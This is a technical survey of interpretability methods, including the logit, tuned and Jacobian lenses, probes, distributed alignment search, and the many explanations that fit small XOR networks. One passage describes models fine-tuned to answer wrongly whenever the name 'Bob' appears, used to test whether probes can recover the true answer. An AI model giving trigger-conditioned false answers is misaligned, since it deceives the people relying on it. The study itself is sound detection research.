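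Suppose there are two classes, U is the identity matrix, h = (0, 0), and class 1 is correct. The loss is ln 2, about 0.69, and its gradient is (-0.5, 0.5). If a block adds (0.2, -0.2), its dot product with the gradient is -0.2, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.2, and the loss actually falls by 0.18. If the block adds (2, -2) instead, the formula predicts a fall of 2, but the loss can't fall by more than 0.69.

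The argument therefore needs small updates, but a plain MLP layer replaces the whole vector rather than updating it. The quantity ℒ(h_l) is also undefined when the widths differ, and when they match, it depends on the arbitrary order and scale of the neurons.

Jastrzębski and colleagues computed the cosine between each block's output and the loss gradient at the block's input in four residual convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average was negative for every block and more negative towards the network's output, reaching about -0.1 in the last block of a 110-layer network. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

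In the two networks that don't use convolutions to change the width between stages, the first block's output could have twice the norm of its input, and deleting that block destroyed the network's accuracy. Most later blocks made small changes, and deleting one of them had little effect. In answer to Alain and Bengio's question, early blocks appear to replace the representation and later ones to refine it. In the other two networks, the convolutions that change the width between stages did most of the replacing.

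Three years before the GPT-2 post on the logit lens, Jastrzębski and colleagues also used the same method, applying the final classifier after individual blocks. Accuracy rose gradually from block to block. They could apply the classifier only in the last stage, because hidden vectors in earlier stages were the wrong size for it.

They also ran the last block of the 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the activations from exploding. Accuracy on test images close to the decision boundary rose from 43 to 53 percent, but there were only about 51 such images, so the gain was about five images. The loss on the full test set got worse. They had no control network without skip connections.

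Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95 percent of the time. The alignment in transformers is weak but systematic. The cosine's magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but the vectors had more than eight million entries, and only 5 percent of cosines between random vectors that long fall below -0.0006.

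### Failures of the logit lens, and the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues found several transformers on which the logit lens fails, although it should work on any transformer if each block makes a small improvement to a running prediction. On a passage they gave to GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no sensible predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read, rather than a plausible next word.

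The lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability it gives each token over a large body of text and compared this with the same average for the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model differ from those of a 12-billion-parameter one by 0.0068 bits.

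"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" suggests two causes for the logit lens's errors. The lens treats the later blocks as if they added nothing, but those blocks may add a vector whose average is far from zero, and the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix U may depend on it. The scale and correlations of the residual stream's coordinates also drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, for example, two coordinates with extreme variance appear at layer 4. All these models have a residual stream, which makes the logit lens well defined but does not guarantee that it is accurate.

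The tuned lens's matrix A_l and offset c_l correct for both problems. Training minimises

`KL( final output || softmax(U norm(A_l h_l + c_l)) )`

averaged over text, where norm is the model's final normalisation. A_l starts as the identity matrix, and training then runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all.

The resulting predictions had lower perplexity than the logit lens's at every layer of the Pythia models and of GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The bias was also much smaller. Belrose and colleagues then measured how hard a question is for Pythia 12B in two ways, by the layer after which a lens's top answer stops changing and by the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. The correlation between the two measures was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11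 tasks. On one of them, QNLI, it was 0.41 with the tuned lens and -0.10 with the logit lens.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model, which better predictions alone don't show. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model's own residual stream. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

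The gap between the trained lens and the logit lens persists in newer models. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained similar lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter models, which choose from roughly 100,000 tokens, the trained lens's top prediction at layer 1 matched the model's final choice about 20 percent of the time. The logit lens recovered almost nothing until the last layers.

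Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the predictive information is present from the start, but hidden in superposition. The 20 percent could also come from what the lens learned in its own training. At layer 1 the stream holds little beyond the current word, and a map trained on 226 million tokens can learn which words usually follow it. The lens would then predict common word pairs correctly whether or not the model's later layers use the same associations.

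### Removing attention but keeping the stream

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried the lens on Mamba and RWKV, language models that carry a fixed-size state from word to word instead of using standard attention. Both models keep a residual stream, and the researchers argue that the lens conceptually needs only residual blocks with normalisation at their inputs.

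Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and on a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model. As in transformers, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. Mamba's early layers did worse than RWKV's. They attribute this to Mamba's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which makes the lens return the input word at those layers.

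They also tested linear probes on models fine-tuned to answer incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained the probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", which the models answered correctly, and tested them on hard questions that mentioned Bob. The table gives the probes' AUROC averaged over the tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of true from false answers. BTLM-3b-8k is a transformer about the same size as the Mamba model, trained on the same dataset.

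| Probe | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM-3b-8k |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Lenses and probes therefore don't need standard attention. Paulo and colleagues tested only networks with skip connections, so their study can't show that the residual stream is necessary. The argument that it is necessary still rests on the derivation.

In the Bob experiment, a probe trained on the true labels can recover a correct answer that the network doesn't give. A tuned lens would instead learn to reproduce the network's wrong answer, because it is trained on the network's outputs.

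### The tuned lens on a plain MLP

A plain MLP can have a tuned lens too, but it turns into an ordinary linear probe. Take the digit classifier with hidden layers of 200 and 100 neurons. For layer 1, the lens needs a matrix A of 100 rows and 200 columns, and it computes

`U(A h_1 + c) = (U A) h_1 + U c`

The product UA has ten rows and 200 columns, the same shape as a probe's Q, so any tuned lens can be written as a linear probe. Conversely, if the ten rows of U are linearly independent, setting A = Uᵀ(U Uᵀ)⁻¹ Q gives UA = Q for any Q. The two methods can then represent exactly the same functions. The remaining difference is that the tuned lens is trained to match the network's output probabilities.

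In a language model, U does constrain the lens. For the largest GPT-2, A has 2.56 million entries, while a probe with its own readout would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that probes with their own readouts needed more training and often ended up with worse perplexity. In the digit classifier, A is larger than the probe, with 20,000 entries against 2,000 in Q.

If a probe on layer 1 reproduces the network's answers on new inputs, then a linear function of layer 1 is enough to predict those answers. If it fails on layer 1 and succeeds on layer 2, the nonlinear step between them has made the answer linearly readable. A probe on the last hidden layer can always match the network exactly by setting Q = U, even if the network's weights are random, so a match there is no evidence about how the network computes its answer.

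High agreement at an early layer needs a baseline. A probe on raw MNIST pixels is about 92 percent accurate, so it would agree with any accurate digit network on roughly nine images in ten, even before the first layer. Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers can raise this further. A fair test would compare each layer with the raw input and with the same layer of an untrained copy, and attribute only the difference to training.

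Like any probe, this one can't show that later layers use the information it reads. Because it is trained on the network's outputs, it isn't rewarded for learning facts that those outputs don't reflect, but it may still predict the outputs in a different way than the network computes them. Removing the directions the probe relies on and rerunning the network, as Belrose and colleagues did, would test whether later layers use those directions in a plain MLP too.

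### A lens built from derivatives

A newer method replaces the trained matrix with one calculated from the network itself. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. For each layer l they compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final stream vector with respect to the vector at layer l, and average it:

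`J_l = average of ∂h_L / ∂h_l`

The average runs over 1,000 prompts and over pairs of positions in which the output position is the same as the source position or later. The lens then reads

`softmax(U norm(J_l h_l))`

When J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer and miss intermediate steps, because it is trained to match the output. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² - 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Their lens gave "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word was in the model's output.

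Gurnee and colleagues also checked the readings by intervention. When the model had chosen an item from a category, such as a sport, they swapped that item's direction in the stream for another's, and the substitute entered the model's top five outputs in 88 percent of trials. But readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and they say that the plain logit lens captures much of the same structure somewhat less reliably.

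In an informal attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2, the logit lens did better. It ranked the model's eventual next word higher at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The attempt used 30 text sequences, and later 150, instead of 1,000 prompts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and recovering the next word is not the main purpose of the Jacobian lens. However, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words further ahead, which should have suited it better. The result is a reason for caution about small models, but it gives little evidence about models the size of Claude.

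Nothing in the definition requires a residual stream. In a plain MLP with ReLU neurons,

`∂h_L / ∂h_l = D_L W_L ... D_(l+1) W_(l+1)`

so J_l exists whatever the widths, and reordering or rescaling the neurons leaves the reading unchanged. One layer before the last hidden layer, J is W_L with each row multiplied by the fraction of inputs on which that neuron is active. The matrix comes from the network's own derivatives, so unlike a probe it can't draw on a neuron that later layers ignore.

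Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on language models, and its formula suggests a weakness in plain MLPs. Suppose a neuron's activation a ranges evenly from 0 to 4 and the next layer computes ReLU(a - 2) and ReLU(2 - a), which the readout adds to give |a - 2|. The derivative is -1 for half the inputs and +1 for the other half, so it averages to zero and the lens reads 0 for every input, although the output depends entirely on a. A linear probe on a does no better, because the best straight line through a symmetric V is flat. In a residual network, the skip connections add an identity matrix to J_l, which gives the reading a direct term that a plain MLP lacks, though other terms may reinforce or cancel it.

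### Ten classes and fifty thousand words

The logit lens describes a layer in terms of the model's outputs, so even a perfect reading is only as informative as those outputs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, argue that the lens doesn't transfer to models that control robots, because the outputs are movements instead of words. They state this as a premise and do not test it. One of their models, OpenVLA, expresses each action as seven tokens with 256 possible values each. A lens could score these values, but the scores would describe a movement and not a concept behind it.

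A digit classifier has only ten named outputs. Its U turns the 100 activations of the last hidden layer into ten logits, and only the differences between them matter, so the prediction depends on at most nine directions. The activations can change along the other 91 without affecting it. GPT-2's U has many more rows than the residual stream has coordinates, so the full list of scores can preserve every direction in the stream.

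The Claude example worked because "nine" is both an intermediate result and a word in the vocabulary. If an early layer of a digit classifier detects a closed loop, this can appear in the ten-class reading only as higher scores for 0, 6, 8 and 9, which other features could also raise.

The number of possible outputs also affects what counts as good agreement. Matching the final choice 20 percent of the time is far better than guessing among 100,000 tokens, but only twice the chance rate for ten equally common classes. With a large vocabulary, a lens can score misleadingly well by favouring common tokens. In the GPT-2 experiment, keeping only the largest 1 percent of the entries in J made the Jacobian lens appear to win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top predictions across all 60 test prompts consisted of nine filler tokens, such as commas.

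A researcher studying a plain MLP can get around the ten-class limit by training probes on other labels, as Alain and Bengio note. For example, one could label the images that contain a closed loop and find the layer at which a linear classifier detects it. But the researcher has to think of each concept beforehand, whereas a language model's vocabulary already contains tens of thousands of candidates.

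## Swapping activations in small multilayer perceptrons

Activation patching can test whether later layers use what a probe finds, but in a plain MLP the analyst first has to choose which part of a layer to patch. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) used gradient descent to choose the part, and tested this method on a small plain MLP.

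### The hierarchical equality task

The input is a list of four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is the truth value of

`(w = x) = (y = z)`

The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True and (A, B, C, C) is False. Psychologists have long used this task to test reasoning about relations.

Each object is a random vector. The network takes the four concatenated vectors as input, passes them through three hidden ReLU layers as wide as the input (16 or 32 neurons), and outputs one logit for each answer. After training on 1.92 million examples, it answered every test example correctly, including those made of vectors that were not in the training data.

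The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, P for "w equals x" and Q for "y equals z", and outputs True when P and Q have the same value. The table shows one swap of P.

| | Objects | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target input | (A, B, C, C) | False | True | False |
| Source input | (D, D, E, F) | True | False | False |
| After the swap, according to the algorithm | | True (from the source) | True (from the target) | True |

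Both inputs have the answer False, so the answer would stay False if the swap moved nothing or moved the whole layer. Getting the predicted True requires moving P but not Q.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of a layer that holds each variable. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a hidden layer with N neurons, and assigns k dimensions to each variable. DAS then looks for an orthogonal matrix R, in effect a rotation, such that the first k coordinates of Rh hold P and the next k hold Q. Any other coordinates hold neither variable.

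To swap P, DAS computes

`h' = Rᵀ [ (I - D) R h_target + D R h_source ]`

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each of P's coordinates and a 0 everywhere else. The formula rotates both hidden vectors, takes P's coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, and rotates the result back, since Rᵀ undoes R. The remaining layers then run on h'. To swap both variables at once, DAS takes P from one source input and Q from another.

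The algorithm supplies the correct answer for each swap. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to that answer, while the network's weights stay frozen. Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 swaps for each proposed algorithm, and the search took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The final score is the IIA, which is 0.5 for guessing because True and False are equally common.

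### Why single neurons fall short

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that computes "p and q". It has two hidden neurons and no ReLU:

`h_1 = 0.94 p - 0.34 q`

`h_2 = 0.34 p + 0.94 q`

`output = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8`

A positive output means True. Only p = q = 1 gives a positive output (0.08), so the network is correct on every input. With (0, 1) as the target and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm predicts that swapping p gives True. But swapping h_1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26, and swapping h_2 gives -0.34 + 1.28 - 1.8 = -0.86, both of which are False. Each neuron encodes some of both variables, so neither can represent p.

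But the hidden vector is (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back makes the first coordinate p and the second q. Swapping the first coordinate then gives the hidden vector for (1, 1), and the output is True, as predicted.

The equality network showed the same pattern. The table gives the IIA for the algorithm with both P and Q.

| Search method | Neurons per layer | Dimensions per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
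|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DAS | 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DAS | 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| DAS | 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| DAS | 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| DAS | 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Brute-force search over neurons | best found | best found | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Best rotation, rounded to whole neurons | best found | best found | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

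The DAS scores are the best of three runs, measured on the swaps used to fit R. This is a limited concern because an orthogonal 16-by-16 matrix has only 120 free parameters, and the search fitted them to 640,000 swaps.

The brute-force search is a weak baseline because it tried only groups of adjacent neurons. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so these groups are a small, haphazard sample. Testing all of the roughly 600 million groups of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 19 years at the measured speed. The rounded rotation is a better guess at the right neurons, but it isn't exhaustive either. Some group of neurons could therefore beat 0.73, although nothing in the results suggests that one would come close to 1.

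No rotation could have given layer 3 an IIA of 1. Only the readout matrix follows this layer, so the True logit minus the False logit is a sum of three terms, one from P's coordinates, one from Q's and one from the rest. If we keep the target fixed and swap in all four combinations of P and Q, the swaps all succeed only if this sum is positive when P and Q are both True or both False, and negative in the two mixed cases. But the two positive sums would have to add up to the same total as the two negative ones, which is impossible, so at least one swap must fail. That caps the IIA at 0.75 when the combinations are equally common. The measured 0.5 is consistent with the network having already combined P and Q into its answer by layer 3.

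Geiger and colleagues also tried two other algorithms that solve the task, one of which computes only P as an intermediate variable and does the rest in a single step. Its best layer-1 score was 0.90 with 16 neurons and 0.99 with 32. The 0.90 is probably too low, because the rotation that scored 1.00 for P and Q together should do nearly as well when only P is swapped. Gradient descent can evidently miss a good rotation, so a low DAS score is weaker evidence against an algorithm than a high score is for it.

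The other algorithm, which stores the identity of w and does all the comparing in the final step, scored between 0.49 and 0.55 in every layer. A second rotation inside P's own coordinates did not find the identity of w there either, scoring 0.50 to 0.51. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT, a transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of its coordinates at first seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal", but they split almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into one part for each word. BERT was apparently storing the two words, while the plain MLP had computed whether its two objects matched.

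As a check, they also ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance level. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because a wide random layer contains many accidental mechanisms that the search can find. The trained networks were only as wide as their inputs, so this problem doesn't apply to them, but it would apply to a plain MLP with a very wide first layer.

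### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a linear map. DAS rests on the theory of causal abstraction, which sets out when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of a network, and that theory requires only that the map be invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the restriction to linear maps the test means nothing. Any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, provided that five conditions hold:

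1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
3. From every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

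The second condition can fail in a ReLU network, which may discard information. In the equality network, however, Sutter and colleagues compared the activations for 1.28 million random inputs, repeated the test ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

The proof builds φ, the map that replaces R, like a lookup table. Because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not, φ can give each activation vector new coordinates, each of which alone identifies the input. Swapping coordinates between different inputs produces a combination that no single input gives, so the researcher can choose where the inverse of φ sends it. Its coordinates identify the target and source inputs, which determine the answer the algorithm predicts, so the inverse can send the combination to any activation vector from which the network gives that answer. The IIA is then perfect by construction,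 but φ carries out the whole algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent finds such maps in practice. They retrained the equality network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and compared three kinds of map. The first left the neurons as they are and built each variable's group by repeatedly adding the neuron that helped most. The second was the orthogonal matrix of ordinary DAS. The third was non-linear, a ten-layer reversible neural network. The neuron groups generally did worst, making this the third kind of neuron search to do worse than DAS. The orthogonal matrix scored well in the first layer and much worse in the third, as before. The non-linear map was close to perfect in all three layers.

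In the third layer, the readout can't compare P and Q from separate coordinates, so the non-linear map back to the neurons must make the comparison itself. The map's high score is therefore weak evidence about the network.

The same problem appeared in untrained networks. The theorem doesn't cover them, since they don't solve the task, but the non-linear map still reached an IIA of more than 0.8 on an untrained equality network. It reached a perfect IIA on untrained language models from the Pythia family, which had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their task was to complete a sentence that introduces two people and says that one gave something to the other. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task during training, but the map could match every size to the algorithm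 before training.

Learned maps are less powerful than the maps in the theorem. For the algorithm that stores the identity of w, the non-linear map scored about 0.5 on new swaps. It fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly, but reached at most 0.55 on a training set of 1.28 million. In the language-model task, the maps also failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. Both failures look like memorisation. But the map for the equality network scored high on swaps it had not seen in training, so testing on held-out data alone won't catch every misleading map.

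One response is to allow only linear maps, as ordinary DAS does. Sutter and colleagues accept that this avoids the problem, but argue that it assumes networks store information linearly, and that a researcher needs a reason to believe this for the variables in question. Without one, the researcher has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and the earlier debate over how complex a probe should be never settled how to do that. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did, while the eight-layer non-linear map was near perfect throughout. They find this suggestive, but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

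The best support for the linear result on the equality network comes from the cases where the linear search failed. The search could not align P and Q with a small untrained network, with layer 3, or with the identity of w. A method that could fit anything would have succeeded in all three cases, so the search's success in layer 1 of the trained network is good evidence that the later layers use P and Q. It doesn't rule out other algorithms that would pass the same swaps, and researchers can list all such algorithms only for far smaller networks.

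Layer 1 still contains the information needed to recover w, since no two inputs shared the same activations. The failure to find the identity of w shows only that no set of rotated coordinates carries w in a form that affects the later layers as the algorithm predicts.

### Swaps that leave the network's normal range

The swapped vector h' may be one that the network never produces by itself. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, and DAS assigns one variable to their sum and another to their difference. The target's activations are (1, 0) and the source's are (0, 3). Keeping the target's sum of 1 and taking the source's difference of -3 gives (-1, 2). A ReLU neuron can't output -1, but the next layer will still process the vector.

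*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is general. If the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. With enough swaps of single neurons, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

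The same effect appeared in language models with three common methods. One adds the average difference between two sets of activations, another replaces activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and the third, Boundless DAS, is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to use. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural samples are from each other.

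Some of these departures are harmless. If the next weight matrix multiplies a change by zero, the change can't affect the output. Others make the network compute something that it never computes on real inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, a to d, and three neurons in the next layer:

`n_1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)`

`n_2 = ReLU(b - 0.5)`

`n_3 = ReLU(a + b - c - d)`

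The network chooses class A if the sum of the three neurons is positive. Each class has two natural inputs. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5), to the class B activations to turn them into class A activations.

| Input | Activations (a, b, c, d) | n_1 | n_2 | n_3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second of class A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
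| First of class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second of class B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First of class B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second of class B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the output to class A on both class B inputs, so a researcher would conclude that they had found how the network recognises class A. But the first input changes class only through n_3, which is zero on all four natural inputs. The patch therefore relies on a mechanism that the network never uses on those inputs.

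Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a third class, C, depends on another number supplied by the context. With the patch, C wins whenever this number exceeds 0.75, whereas without it C can't win while the number is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the change.

Makelov and colleagues had earlier found a related problem with swaps like those DAS makes, which can change the output by activating a parallel route instead of the variable under study. Wu and colleagues, including some of DAS's developers, argued in reply that such cases may come from particular ways of evaluating the method.

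The remedy that Grant and colleagues test is an extra training term for the rotation, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose that a swap should produce a vector with P True and Q True. They average the natural activations of inputs that have those values, call the average h_CL, and compute

`L_CL = ½ ||h' - h_CL||² - ½ cos(h', h_CL)`

The first term pulls the swapped vector towards the average, and the second aligns its direction with the average's. The full objective is the ordinary DAS loss plus ε times L_CL. In tests with Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought the swapped activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the IIA.

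They also used a small MLP to test a version that applies the loss only to the coordinates assigned to each variable and uses it in place of the ordinary DAS loss. The MLP's inputs imitated the activations of a hidden layer, with ten classes arranged on a grid of two features and 16 further dimensions of noise. They measured the gap between swapped and natural activations by the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other.

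| Loss used to fit the rotation | Distance from natural activations | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAS loss | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The two rotations have nearly the same IIA. They differed when the classes were split into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, with the rotation fitted on one group and tested on the other. The rotation fitted with the counterfactual latent loss transferred better, and across runs a smaller distance on the training classes correlated with a higher IIA on the unseen ones.

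Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating an unused mechanism but does not remove it. They have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and they tested the narrower version of the loss only in simple artificial settings. They recommend reporting how far the swapped activations depart from natural ones and repeating each intervention in different contexts.

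All their maps were linear. A non-linear map could stay close to natural activations and still be untrustworthy. If the network gives an answer with some margin on a real input, it gives the same answer for every activation vector close enough to that input's own. The lookup table in the theorem could therefore send its swapped combinations to such vectors, keeping a perfect IIA while staying arbitrarily close to natural activations.

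## How many explanations fit one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) counted how many explanations can fit one network by listing and testing candidates for very small plain MLPs that compute logic functions. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two input bits is 1.

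For Méloux and colleagues, an explanation consists of an algorithm (here a combination of logic gates) and the location of each gate in the network. They call this a computational abstraction. Researchers usually look for one in either of two ways. Some first find a part of the network that does the job and then work out what its neurons compute. Others start from an algorithm and search for it among the neurons, as Geiger and colleagues did with the equality task. Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies.

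### Finding the circuit first

A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that contains a path from input to output. The XOR network has 18 connections, so it has at most 2^18 = 262,144 subsets of connections to check. For each circuit, the researchers deleted everything else and ran what remained as a separate network. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree:

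`circuit error = 1 - (number of inputs where S(x) = g(x)) / (number of inputs)`

S is the function the circuit computes, and g is the function the full network computes. The search found 85 circuits with zero error.

The next step was to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. The researchers set a boundary for each neuron and read activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. They accepted a gate only if the mapping from activations to bits was consistent:

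`τ(network(h)) = gate(τ(h))`

where h holds the activations of the neurons feeding into this one, and τ converts activations to bits. Converting the inputs to bits and applying the gate must give the same answer as letting the network compute the activation and converting that. The search worked through the layers in order and branched wherever more than one gate fitted.

The 85 perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 pairs of a circuit and a complete assignment of gates to its neurons. The criteria allow more, because they also permit spreading one gate over several neurons, which the search never did.

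### Proposing the algorithm first

For the other strategy, Méloux and colleagues listed the formulas that compute XOR using AND, OR and NOT, nested at most three deep to match the network's three layers of weights. There are 56 of these candidates, counting formulas that differ only in operand order as one, and that number does not depend on what the network learned.

The researchers tested each algorithm by assigning its intermediate gates to different groups of whole neurons, without rotating the activations first, and scoring each placement by its IIA. In the main example they tested only two algorithms, and both had placements with a perfect IIA. Removing placements nested inside others left 159 ways to locate the two algorithms in one network. Testing more algorithms could only have raised that number.

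Together, the two strategies gave 45,702 computational abstractions for a network with seven neurons, including the output neuron. Méloux and colleagues consider most of them incompatible, because they either involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

### Two interpretations of one circuit

They list some of the explanations in full for another network of the same shape, also trained on XOR. One of its 59 perfect circuits has 24 consistent interpretations, two of which illustrate the conflict. In both, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes "not both inputs are 1" and another computes "neither input is 1". They differ on the two neurons in the second hidden layer, called u and v here.

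| Inputs | Activation of u | u in interpretation 1 | u in interpretation 2 | Activation of v | v in interpretation 1 | v in interpretation 2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | middle | 1 | 0 | middle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | lowest | 0 | 0 | highest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | highest | 1 | 1 | lowest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron has three activation levels, so its boundary can go in two places. Interpretation 1 puts the boundary at 0.151 for u and 0.777 for v. Neuron u then means "the inputs match", and the output is "not u" and ignores v. Interpretation 2 puts it at 0.397 for u and 0.987 for v. Neuron u then means "both inputs are 1", v means "exactly one input is 1", and the output copies v and ignores u.

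Both interpretations are right about all four inputs, but they make different predictions about interventions. Suppose a researcher runs the circuit on (0, 1) and overwrites u with its value from (1, 1). Interpretation 1 predicts that the output changes to 0, and interpretation 2 predicts that it stays at 1. At least one of them must be wrong, but the consistency test can't show which because it never creates this combination of activations.

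A stricter test, based on swaps, eliminated most candidates but still left more than one explanation. Only four of the 56 formulas had placements with a perfect IIA in this network, 12 placements in all. One of the four is "(a or b) and not (a and b)", and its "a or b" could be in either of two first-layer neurons.

These counts include some explanations that barely differ. The 24 interpretations of the circuit use only six sets of boundaries. Interpretations with the same boundaries give every neuron the same bit on all four inputs. They may name different gates, but those gates differ only on combinations of bits that never occur. The four surviving formulas form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair are the same computation with some intermediate 0s and 1s swapped. Counting each pair once reduces the 12 placements to six. If the same fourfold duplication held throughout the main example,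 its 45,543 interpretations would still include more than 11,000 distinct ones.

### Network size, tasks and training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two hidden layers of equal width, trained on various logic gates. The table gives the number of explanations found per network.

| Networks compared | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 2 neurons (median) | 38 | 8 |
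| Hidden layers of 5 neurons (median) | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Trained without input noise (mean) | 107,000 | 9.86 |
| Trained with input noise (mean) | 285,000 | 9.89 |

The circuit-first numbers in the width comparison are lower bounds because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network. They limited the search because a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each has 40 connections, and so about a trillion subsets of connections. The medians exclude networks where a search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

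In the circuit-first count, noise cut the number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 on average, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. It made no significant difference to the algorithm-first count.

Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced both counts, up to four gates. Beyond four, the changes were not statistically significant. This fits the idea that a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity for alternative explanations. It also suggests that the counts for XOR are so large partly because the task has only four distinct inputs for an explanation to get right.

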